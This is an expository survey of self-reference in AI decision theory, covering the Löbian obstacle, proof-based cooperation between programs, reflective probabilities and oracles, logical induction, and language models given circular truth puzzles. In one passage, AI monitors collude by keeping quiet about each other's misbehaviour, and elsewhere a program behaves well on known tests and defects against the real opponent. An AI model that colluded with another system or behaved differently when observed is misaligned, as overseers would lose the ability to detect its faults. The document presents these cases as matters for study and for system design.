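Hardly any AI system decides what to do by looking for a proof, and critics argue that the discoverers of the Löbian obstacle created the problem by choosing an unsuitable model. Fallenstein and Soares agree that the model is unrealistic and that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they have two reasons for using it anyway.

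The successor's program is a mathematical object, so logic is well suited to reasoning about it. To be extremely confident about some property of its successor, a system will probably need a proof. Errors also accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without one is only about 37 per cent.

This is a reason to use proofs, but it does not necessarily show that the obstacle is important. Engineers already prove that programs meet their specifications without proving the proof system sound from within, because they accept it on other grounds. The obstacle arises only when a successor's safety depends on its future proofs being correct and the agent that must approve it can judge correctness only by the same theory. If people continue to decide which successors to approve, they can trust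 T without having proved it sound, as mathematicians trust ZFC.

The other reason is that similar problems may arise without proofs. Christiano and others designed a system that uses probabilities to get around the obstacle, but it runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The story of the button requires only an agent that treats its successor's judgement as a reason not to act now. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares consider the wider question of how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. For a system that learns from data, the button is a better warning than Löb's theorem. Such a system has no fixed list of theorems for Löb's theorem to apply to, but it can still leave a task to a later version that will do the same.

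## Programs that read each other's source code

Löb's theorem stops an agent from approving its successor, but it can also help two programs cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they will not. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 points each | you get 0, the other gets 3 |
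| You defect | you get 3, the other gets 0 | 1 point each |

Each player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. They play only one round, so neither can punish the other later.

Suppose each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied this game in 2004, called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium, but in some other equilibria both programs cooperate.

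A program could try to predict its opponent's choice by running the opponent's code. But if the opponent works the same way, it will run the first program's code, which will run the opponent's again, and neither program will ever reach a decision. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that a little randomness solves this problem. Each program cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The chain of simulations eventually ends in a decision to cooperate, which every program in the chain then copies.

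Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, but the program defects against anything else, so a player who submits different code gets at most 1 point. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that this is fragile, because both programs defect if one player adds a comment that has no effect on the program, or writes it in Python when the other player used C++.

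### Searching for a proof of cooperation

A more robust program searches all proofs of up to k symbols in a fixed theory T. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls this program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation"; earlier papers call it FairBot.

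DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, provided k is large enough for the short proof that the program cooperates. It defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof of cooperation. As long as T proves only truths, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, but most people expect them to defect. Each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on, and neither contains an instruction to go first. When Critch and colleagues surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, around 95 per cent predicted defection.

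Mihály Bárász and five colleagues introduced this kind of cooperation in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), for idealised programs that can search through proofs of any length. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives this short derivation. Let P be the statement that the two programs cooperate. If T proves P, both programs find the proof and cooperate. T can prove this from their code, so T proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves P.

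A real program has to stop searching at some point. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k symbols". The code of two DUPOCs guarantees □ₖP → P but not □P → P, because they would never find a longer proof. Critch therefore proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let P(k) be a statement about the number k. In the case needed here, the theorem is:

if T proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for every k, then T proves P(k) for every k above some threshold.

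For two DUPOCs, P(k) states that they cooperate when their limit is k. The proof uses a sentence ψ like the one in the proof of Löb's theorem, but with a limit on length. Let s be the square root of k, and write P for P(k). The diagonal lemma supplies ψ with

ψ ↔ (□ₛψ → P)

So ψ states that if ψ itself has a proof of at most s symbols, the programs cooperate. Now let k be large.

1. Suppose ψ has a proof of at most s symbols.
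2. T can check that proof, which gives a second proof, this time of □ₛψ. Critch expects that in practical proof systems the second proof need only be longer by a constant factor.
3. The first proof establishes □ₛψ → P, and the second establishes □ₛψ. Together they give a proof of P. It has fewer than k symbols, because s is a tiny fraction of k.
4. Both programs search all proofs of up to k symbols, so they find a proof of P and cooperate.
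5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if ψ has a proof of at most s symbols, then P. That is what ψ states, so ψ is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 are a proof of ψ. The argument is the same for every large k, so the proof for a particular k only has to fill in the number. Its length grows with the number of digits in k, which is eventually far below s. So ψ does have a proof of at most s symbols.
7. By line 5, the programs cooperate.

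The gap between the lengths in line 6 widens quickly as k grows. If k is a trillion, s is a million, but k has only 40 binary digits.

Neither program runs the other. Only line 4 uses their code, and it relies on one fact, that both programs cooperate if there is a short enough proof of cooperation. Critch extends the theorem to any two programs that respond to such a proof in this way, if they allow longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. The programs can be written in different languages and have different limits.

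Two DUPOCs also form a program equilibrium, since a player whose program defects against DUPOC gets at most 1 point. Critch compares this to Newcomb's problem. When one program is about to print its answer, the other has already made its decision, so printing "defect" seems to gain a point. But a program that would print "defect" then would have different code, and its opponent could not have proved that it would cooperate.

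### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating searches

Two DUPOCs cooperate exactly when they find a proof that they will, so P is equivalent to □ₖP. This makes P a bounded version of Henkin's sentence, which states its own provability. When k is large, the bounded theorem rules out a failed search followed by defection, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. Without the theorem, P looks as unsettled as the truth-teller, because the code seems compatible with either outcome.

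The sentence ψ has the form of Curry's sentence, but here it doesn't lead to a false conclusion. Smullyan's reasoner came to believe in Santa Claus because he started from the bad premise that if he ever believed in Santa Claus, Santa Claus would exist. The corresponding premise about two DUPOCs is true, because a proof that they will cooperate makes them cooperate.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called AntiBot. When it plays against a copy of itself, AntiBot looks for a proof of up to k symbols that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate, and T would have proved something false. So if T proves only truths, there is no such proof, and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of up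 to k symbols, which makes it a bounded version of the Gödel sentence. Like the red-and-green box, AntiBot does the opposite of what is forecast, but the predictor had to give the box an answer, whereas a proof search can end without finding a proof.

A self-fulfilling search does not always help the players. Two copies of CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other when k is large, even though CUPOD cooperates by default and might seem more likely to cooperate than DUPOC. The proof is the same seven lines with "cooperate" replaced by "defect". In both cases, Löb's theorem implies that the programs find a proof of the outcome they search for.

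Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by designing a theory in which the names of the two actions are interchangeable. One name stands for 0 and the other for 1, but the axioms do not specify which is which, so swapping the names throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, which leaves the match the same except that the players have traded places. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

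### What the search costs and how the wording matters

Small differences in what a program searches for can change its behaviour completely. Critch and colleagues proposed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They intended it as a defence against exploitation and expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, Critch's program defects against every opponent. In classical logic, the quoted statement is true whenever the program does not cooperate. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, the program finds such a proof.

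Since mistakes of this kind are easy to make, Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a proof-checking program like Isabelle. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines. Lean checks every step, so this does not make the proofs less reliable, but people still have to check that the basic definitions express what they should.

Twelve programs can form 78 pairings, including each program with itself, and Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof that a search fails must be. For example, one program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is exactly CUPOD. Against DUPOC, its search for a proof fails, so it cooperates. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that this search, which also covers proofs of up to k symbols, fails. Nobody knows whether such a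 proof exists. To get DUPOC's cooperation, a program must therefore cooperate in a way that DUPOC can verify. Critch and colleagues see this as an incentive to write clear code, but it also means that DUPOC may defect against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse.

The seven lines show that a proof exists, but DUPOC still has to find it. If it tries strings of symbols in alphabetical order, the time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With ten symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, too many for any computer to check. Duclaux and colleagues therefore worked out what the programs do by proving theorems, without running the searches. The argument also doesn't establish how large k has to be.

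Critch and colleagues suggest trying promising proofs first. If both programs begin with the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, they finish almost immediately. But a prepared proof has to fit the details of both programs, so it helps less as people write their programs more freely. This brings back some of the fragility of programs that cooperate only with exact copies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the theorem a proof of concept, which seems right because it shows that transparent programs can cooperate for this reason, but not that any existing ones do.

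### Partial transparency and collusion

In practice, programs often have only partial information about how their opponents work. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. Their modified DUPOC looks for proofs that these opponents would cooperate with it if they could identify it. It cooperates if the opponents for which it finds a proof have a total probability that reaches a chosen threshold, which is set higher for more caution. This version can be exploited, because the actual opponent may be one for which it found no proof.

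Partial information helps only if it reveals something about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the equilibria in which each player submits a single program have the same outcomes as without any transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. For example, if you can observe a program only on a known set of test cases, your opponent can submit one that cooperates on the tests and defects against you.

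They also ran experiments with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and four that test how the opponent treats simpler programs. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They calculated the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. When they added two programs, each designed to defect against one particular opponent, 97.5 per cent of the populations ended in full cooperation.

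Partial transparency came from signals about how similarly two programs behave or how similar their code is. Transparency here is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Level of caution | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
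| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these values, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they kept cycling. These sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that programs in the unsettled pairings do not find the proofs in question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but so do some ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them.

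More transparency can also reduce cooperation. Two CUPODs cooperate when k is too small for them to prove anything about each other, and defect when k is large. Critch and colleagues think the same could happen to institutions that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. They recommend that such institutions adopt a policy like DUPOC's before revealing how they work.

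People outside the game may not want the cooperation that transparency can produce. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI systems deployed to check one another, for example with one monitoring another. Suppose each system would gain by reporting the other's misbehaviour, but both would prefer that neither reports than that both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues define collusion as agents coordinating on an outcome that suits their own preferences but defeats the purpose of the arrangement. They conclude that designers should pay attention to how much such systems can learn about each other. The theorem about substitutions supports this advice, because it shows that conditional cooperation needs information about behaviour. The experiments support it less strongly, because they use programs a few lines long and did not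 test whether language models respond to transparency in the same way.

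## Agents that assign probabilities to their own behaviour

The red-and-green box can make any forecast wrong because its predictor has to answer yes or no. If the answer can be a probability, many paradoxes of this kind disappear, but the agent giving it has to accept some uncertainty about itself.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability, Pr(⌜A⌝), to every sentence A of a language that contains arithmetic and can mention the agent's own probabilities. The probabilities are coherent if the agent is certain of every theorem and Pr(⌜A⌝) = Pr(⌜A ∧ B⌝) + Pr(⌜A ∧ ¬B⌝) for any A and B. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that coherent probabilities amount to a probability distribution over the consistent ways of assigning true or false to all the sentences.

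Choose a fraction p between 0 and 1, and let G now be a sentence with

G ↔ Pr(⌜G⌝) < p

As in the liar paradox, an agent that always knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently assign any probability to G. If Pr(⌜G⌝) were below p, the agent would be certain of this and therefore certain of G, so Pr(⌜G⌝) would be 1. If Pr(⌜G⌝) were p or more, the agent would be certain that G was false, so Pr(⌜G⌝) would be 0.

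Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász avoided it in 2013 with a slightly weaker requirement, which they called a reflection principle. For all fractions a and b and every sentence A:

if a < Pr(⌜A⌝) < b, then the agent is certain that a < Pr(⌜A⌝) < b.

Only one value of Pr(⌜G⌝) is now stable.

- If Pr(⌜G⌝) is below p, the agent is certain that it is below p. It is then certain of G, so Pr(⌜G⌝) is 1, which is not below p.
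- If Pr(⌜G⌝) is above p, the agent is certain that it is above p. It is then certain that G is false, so Pr(⌜G⌝) is 0, which is not above p.
- So Pr(⌜G⌝) = p.

The remaining value causes no contradiction because the inequalities in the principle are strict. Let p be 0.8. The agent is certain that its probability for G lies between 0.79 and 0.81, between 0.799 and 0.801, and within every narrower range around 0.8. But "my probability for G is below 0.8" is equivalent to G, so the agent gives it a probability of 0.8 too, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that the value is 0.8 or more. The agent is therefore still uncertain about its own probability, though by less than any positive number. If the principle also covered ranges that include their endpoints, the agent would be certain that the value was exactly 0.8, and the contradiction would return.

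Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that coherent probabilities can satisfy the principle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because the language can describe its own probabilities almost correctly, although it cannot define its own truth. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the draft, suspected that the theorem was trivial and that probabilities of 0 and 1 alone would satisfy the principle. That cannot be right if the principle applies to sentences about Pr, because G must then have probability p.

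This loophole makes the agent violate a condition that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, that the probability of "every number has property F" should be the limit of the probabilities that all the numbers up to n have it. For every positive whole number n, the agent is certain that Pr(⌜G⌝) is greater than 0.8 − 1/n. Together these claims imply that Pr(⌜G⌝) is at least 0.8, but the agent gives that only a 20 per cent chance. A theory that is not ω-consistent has a similar flaw, since it proves every instance of a generalisation and also proves that the generalisation is false.

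The Alignment Forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* shows that the agent also cannot recognise that it satisfies the principle. Let R be the statement that the agent's probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle. Anyone who assumes R can repeat the argument above and conclude that Pr(⌜G⌝) is exactly p, which makes G false. So R implies ¬G, and the probability of R is at most that of ¬G, which is 1 − p. There is a sentence like G for every p below 1, so the probability of R must be 0. The agent can be certain that it is coherent, but then it must also be certain that it does not satisfy the principle, even though it does.

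*How to express self-referential probability* applies Kripke's construction to probability, so that some claims about a sentence's probability remain undefined, as the liar does. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that whatever a theory proves has probability 1. This principle resembles the soundness schema but is weaker, because a sentence with probability 1 can still be false. The paper therefore suggests that a reasonable theory can consistently adopt it. An agent that acted on probabilities might then be able to rely on its own proofs despite the Löbian obstacle.

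### Reflective oracles

Programs that try to predict one another face a similar problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates it with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other, no pair of choices is possible, because the loser would have foreseen the result and chosen differently. A device that could tell whether any ordinary program will stop would not help, because it could not in general predict programs that use the device.

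A reflective oracle can. Consider programs that may toss coins and consult the oracle. A query consists of a program M, which is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, and a fraction p. The oracle returns 1 or 0 according to these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either, at random, with any probabilities.

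M may itself consult the oracle, and each of the oracle's random answers is independent of the others.

Suppose M asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were less than 0.5, M would output 1 more than half the time, and the rules would require x to be 1. If x were greater than 0.5, M would output 1 less than half the time, and x would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x is 0.5. The oracle returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and M outputs 1 half the time. The oracle is never wrong, even though M always does the opposite of what it answers, because the rules allow either answer when the probability is exactly 0.5.

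Brouwer's theorem guaranteed a correct public forecast when the public's reaction had no jumps. Here the required value of x jumps from 1 to 0 as x passes 0.5, but at 0.5 the rules allow every value from 0 to 1, which fills the gap. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that allow a range of values at some points. There are infinitely many programs and queries, so Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all of them at once.

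An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the actions have expected utilities u₀ and u₁. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. It takes action 1 if the oracle returns 1, and action 0 otherwise. If the actions are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random.

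In matching pennies, each agent has to play heads exactly half the time. If one agent favoured heads, the other would have a unique best reply, and the first would then want to change. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle therefore determines which one they play, much as a trusted forecaster can determine whether a bank run happens. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Two DUPOCs would cooperate, but these agents defect because each treats the other's choice as fixed when evaluating its own.

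In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show how a program can use the oracle to estimate a probability. The program checks whether the probability is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on, halving the range each time. It can estimate the probability as closely as needed, but it can never find out that the probability is exactly 0.5. If M could find this out about itself, it could respond by always outputting 1, contradicting that probability. M is therefore much like the agent that cannot tell whether its probability for G is above or below 0.8.

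### A market in sentences

A coherent agent is already certain of everything that follows from its axioms, so it has no need to think. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, the agent is as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not calculated the digit would give 7 a probability of about 10 per cent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities as this person does and improves them over time.

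"Logical Induction" describes an algorithm's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the algorithm sets the prices, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Traders buy and sell shares using strategies that a program can calculate in polynomial time, meaning the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. If no trader can do this, the sequence of prices is a logical inductor.

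Suppose that a program gives a single output, and that the market prices "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at 80 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.60. At most one sentence is true, so the trader pays out at most $1 and gains at least 60 cents. If the market repeated this mistake for program after program, the trader's gains would have no limit. The two prices must therefore eventually add up to at most about $1, even for programs that nobody has run yet. Similarly, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches 10 cents for large n, as long as no efficient method predicts the digits better.

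For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Gₙ that is equivalent to "on day n, the price of Gₙ is below 80 cents". If the price were often well below 80 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying on those days, because Gₙ would be true each time. If it were often well above 80 cents, a trader could do the same by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Gₙ on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows.

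Each price is still either below 80 cents or not, but a trader cannot exploit this by switching abruptly from buying just below 80 cents to selling just above, because its orders have to change continuously with the price. The algorithm can therefore choose a price at which the traders' combined orders nearly cancel out, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a price exists.

Logical inductors also learn to trust their later prices. Roughly, if we suppose that the price of A on some later day will be above p, then A should now have a probability of at least p. This can't hold exactly, because G₁₀₀ is false if its price on day 100 is above 80 cents, so on that supposition its probability should be 0.

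Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a gradual threshold. Let W be a weight that is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises steadily to 1 as the price rises to p + δ, and remains at 1 above that. If we count A as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, the theorem is

expected value of A × W ≥ p × expected value of W

apart from an error that disappears as the days go by. An inductor that has learned the pattern expects the price of Gₙ to be so close to 80 cents that W is almost 0, so the paradoxical sentences do not violate the inequality.

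A logical inductor can expect its later beliefs to be better than its present ones without knowing what they will be. Löb's theorem rules out this form of trust for an agent that relies on proofs. However, the result about inductors concerns beliefs rather than actions. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about which questions to think about next.

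The algorithm's probabilities also agree with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It becomes almost certain that its axioms have no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, even when n grows much too fast for it to check every such proof. But if the axioms are sound, they neither prove nor refute their own consistency, so the probability it assigns to "these axioms are consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

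### The grain of truth problem

An agent that interacts with other agents also has to learn how they behave. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it observes more. It can never learn that it is in a world to which it initially gave zero probability. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, has every computable environment on its list and gives simpler ones more weight. But AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not on the list.

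Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer stated the general problem in 1993. Players need beliefs that give some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the other players actually use. So if all the players respond as well as possible to their beliefs, each player must consider the others' best responses possible.

Small classes of strategies can meet this condition. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, and each assumes the other will cooperate until some round t and then defect, or defect permanently as soon as their opponent does. The best response to these beliefs is to start defecting at some round, perhaps just before the other player seems likely to, and that response belongs to the same class. But the class is tiny, and the players already know which game they are playing.

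Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem for a much larger class of strategies, those a program can follow with the help of a reflective oracle. Ordinarily, nobody can list exactly the programs that always produce an action, because no program can determine which of them will run for ever. They extend the oracle so that when a program might never stop, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible actions. Every program then defines a strategy, so players can assign a probability to every program on the list. The class contains all computable strategies and a best response to any reasonable beliefs about the class.

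Players who repeat a known game and observe each other's moves eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising in matching pennies, where the equilibrium strategy is random, because an agent that maximises expected utility never has to act at random. In their solution, the randomness comes from the oracle.

When the players don't know the game, maximizing expected utility is not enough, because a player may think the actions that would reveal the game are too dangerous to try. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. The player picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. For any computable game and any margin of error, the probability that a player's strategy is within that margin of the best response approaches 1.

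John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet several apparently natural conditions, including that the players learn to predict each other and always have a good response available. One of his conditions is that for every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy uses only actions to which the random one gives more than a fixed probability. The oracle's class does not satisfy this condition. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what program number t is likely to do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is on the list of programs, so in some round it takes an action to which this strategy gives zero probability.

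Another impossibility result, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is harder to dismiss. They add a small random amount to each payoff, so no two actions are exactly equally good. Players then have no reason to randomise in matching pennies, and they cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, which excludes arbitrary changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions are exactly equally good. This is a valid reply to the theorem, but it means the solution depends on exact ties.

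### Agents that predict themselves

Planning usually means working out the best action for every later situation. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its later actions instead. It has one model of the environment and another of its own behaviour. At each step it takes the action that would give the highest expected reward if it then behaved as the self-model predicts.

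For this to work, the self-model must assign the resulting strategy a nonzero probability. Catt and colleagues assumed this but gave no example. Wyeth and colleagues prove that an example exists if the self-model covers all strategies that use a reflective oracle. They do not prove that the agent always becomes as good as one that plans. That requires another technical condition, which nobody has shown to hold for any class of strategies and environments.

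*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two models. Its agent predicts its observations and actions together, as parts of one universe that contains it. The agent's own choices can then be evidence about other agents, whereas the players in the repeated games of Wyeth and colleagues have separate beliefs about each player's strategy.

Suppose two copies of Meulemans and colleagues' agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each expects the other to make the same choice it does, so each expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and both cooperate. Unlike DUPOC, which needed the other program's source code and a proof, this agent only needs to believe that the other agent is similar to it.

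Meulemans and colleagues argue that this belief is reasonable and not a special assumption. Their agents, like AIXI, give more weight to simpler universes. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of one agent's description also applies to the other.

Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to ensure that the universes an agent considers include the actual one. They prove that their agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. This is weaker than an equilibrium based on the actual relations. For example, an agent that never cooperates may never discover that its copy would have cooperated too.

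### What Ann cannot believe about Bob

The grain of truth theorem shows that players can have consistent beliefs about each other, but not that they can have every belief they can describe. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a counterexample in 2006:

"Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

Here a person's assumption is their strongest belief, the one that implies all their other beliefs. Yamada gives a version in terms of possible states, each of which determines which states Ann and Bob consider possible. Bob assumes a statement if the states he considers possible are exactly those in which it is true.

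Let D be true in a state w if, in every state that Ann considers possible at w, Bob rules out w. D represents the statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Suppose that in some state w, Ann believes that Bob assumes D.

1. If D is true at w, take any state v that Ann considers possible. At v, Bob considers exactly the D-states possible, and w is one of them. But D is true at w, so at v Bob rules out w. This is a contradiction.
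2. If D is false at w, there is a state v that Ann considers possible and in which Bob does not rule out w. But at v he considers only D-states possible, so D is true at w. This is a contradiction too.

So Ann can never believe that Bob assumes D, even in a model where he does. Brandenburger and Keisler concluded that no model contains every belief the players' language can express, if the language is rich enough to describe the model itself.

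Yamada points out that, unlike a Moore sentence about oneself, Ann cannot believe this as long as her beliefs are consistent, whether or not she notices what she believes. The contradiction comes from the definition of D, which resembles Bertrand Russell's set of all sets that are not members of themselves. The argument also works for a longer chain of people.

Probabilities do not refute this theorem, but they seem to make D harder to use. If "Bob rules out w" means that he gives w probability exactly 0, a player with a reflective oracle cannot reliably check whether he does, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the number in the query.

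### What it takes to compute them

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. If one were, a second program could estimate in advance how likely the oracle was to return 1 to a question about the second program, and then always do the opposite of the likelier answer. But some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to the correct values, although it can't determine how close they are at any point. The strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct are limit-computable for the same reason.

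Some probabilities are even harder to compute. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers those that satisfy Gaifman's condition and treat the numbers as just 0, 1, 2 and so on. They would give probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If they were definable in arithmetic, arithmetical truth would be too, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Everything limit-computable is definable in arithmetic, so these probabilities are not limit-computable either. The probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors violate Gaifman's condition, so this result does not apply to them, but the proof that they exist gives no method of calculating them.

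A logical inductor is an ordinary program, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its computing time inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. The prices it approaches are limit-computable, so they also violate Gaifman's condition.

Players who use reflective oracles must also share one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to justify for an agent that only predicts itself. Meulemans and colleagues offer their agents as an idealised model of AI systems built on foundation models, which, like the agents, use a single model to predict both actions and observations. The real systems have no oracle, so only experiments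 can show how well they predict their own behaviour.

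## Language models given self-referential sentences

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue it. How they handle a self-referential sentence depends on this training, not on a built-in theory of truth or proof. The training text presumably included much of the literature on paradoxes. Researchers can still test the models on such sentences and ask them to predict their own answers.

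### Circular sentences with exactly one solution

The liar has no consistent truth value, and the truth-teller has two. Sentences that refer to each other in a circle can also have exactly one solution. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, used puzzles of this kind to see whether language models would mistake them for paradoxes. In one puzzle there are four utterances:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "A is true or C is false, but not both."
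- C: "B is false and D is true."
- D: "C is true or A is true, or both."

The question is whether D is true. A model can answer TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED (some solutions make D true and others make it false) or INCONSISTENT (there is no solution).

Kripke's step-by-step evaluation can't solve this puzzle. All four utterances start out undefined, and each can be evaluated only after another has been, so they all stay undefined. But one can solve the puzzle by considering the utterances together.

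1. A states that B is true, so A and B have the same truth value.
2. Suppose C is false. Then B is true exactly when A is not, which contradicts line 1. So C is true.
3. C states that B is false and D is true, so both of these hold. By line 1, A is false as well.
4. These values fit the other two utterances. B is false because neither of its halves holds, and D is true because C is.

The correct answer is therefore TRUE.

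For each puzzle, Bae made two twins that have the same solution as the original. The grounded twin replaces enough references with their correct values to break the circle. In the example, A becomes "FALSE", C becomes "TRUE and TRUE", and D becomes "C is true or FALSE". Evaluation then settles A and C in the first round and B and D in the second. The constraint twin expresses the original conditions as a list of clauses about bits, with no mention of truth. One clause requires bit A to be 0, bit C to be 0, or bit D to be 1.

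Four open models from 2024 and 2025 answered 56 puzzles that each have exactly one solution, along with the puzzles' twins. The table gives the percentage of answers that were INCONSISTENT, all of which were wrong.

| Model | Circular puzzle | Grounded twin | Constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55.4 | 43.8 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.8 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
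| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 |

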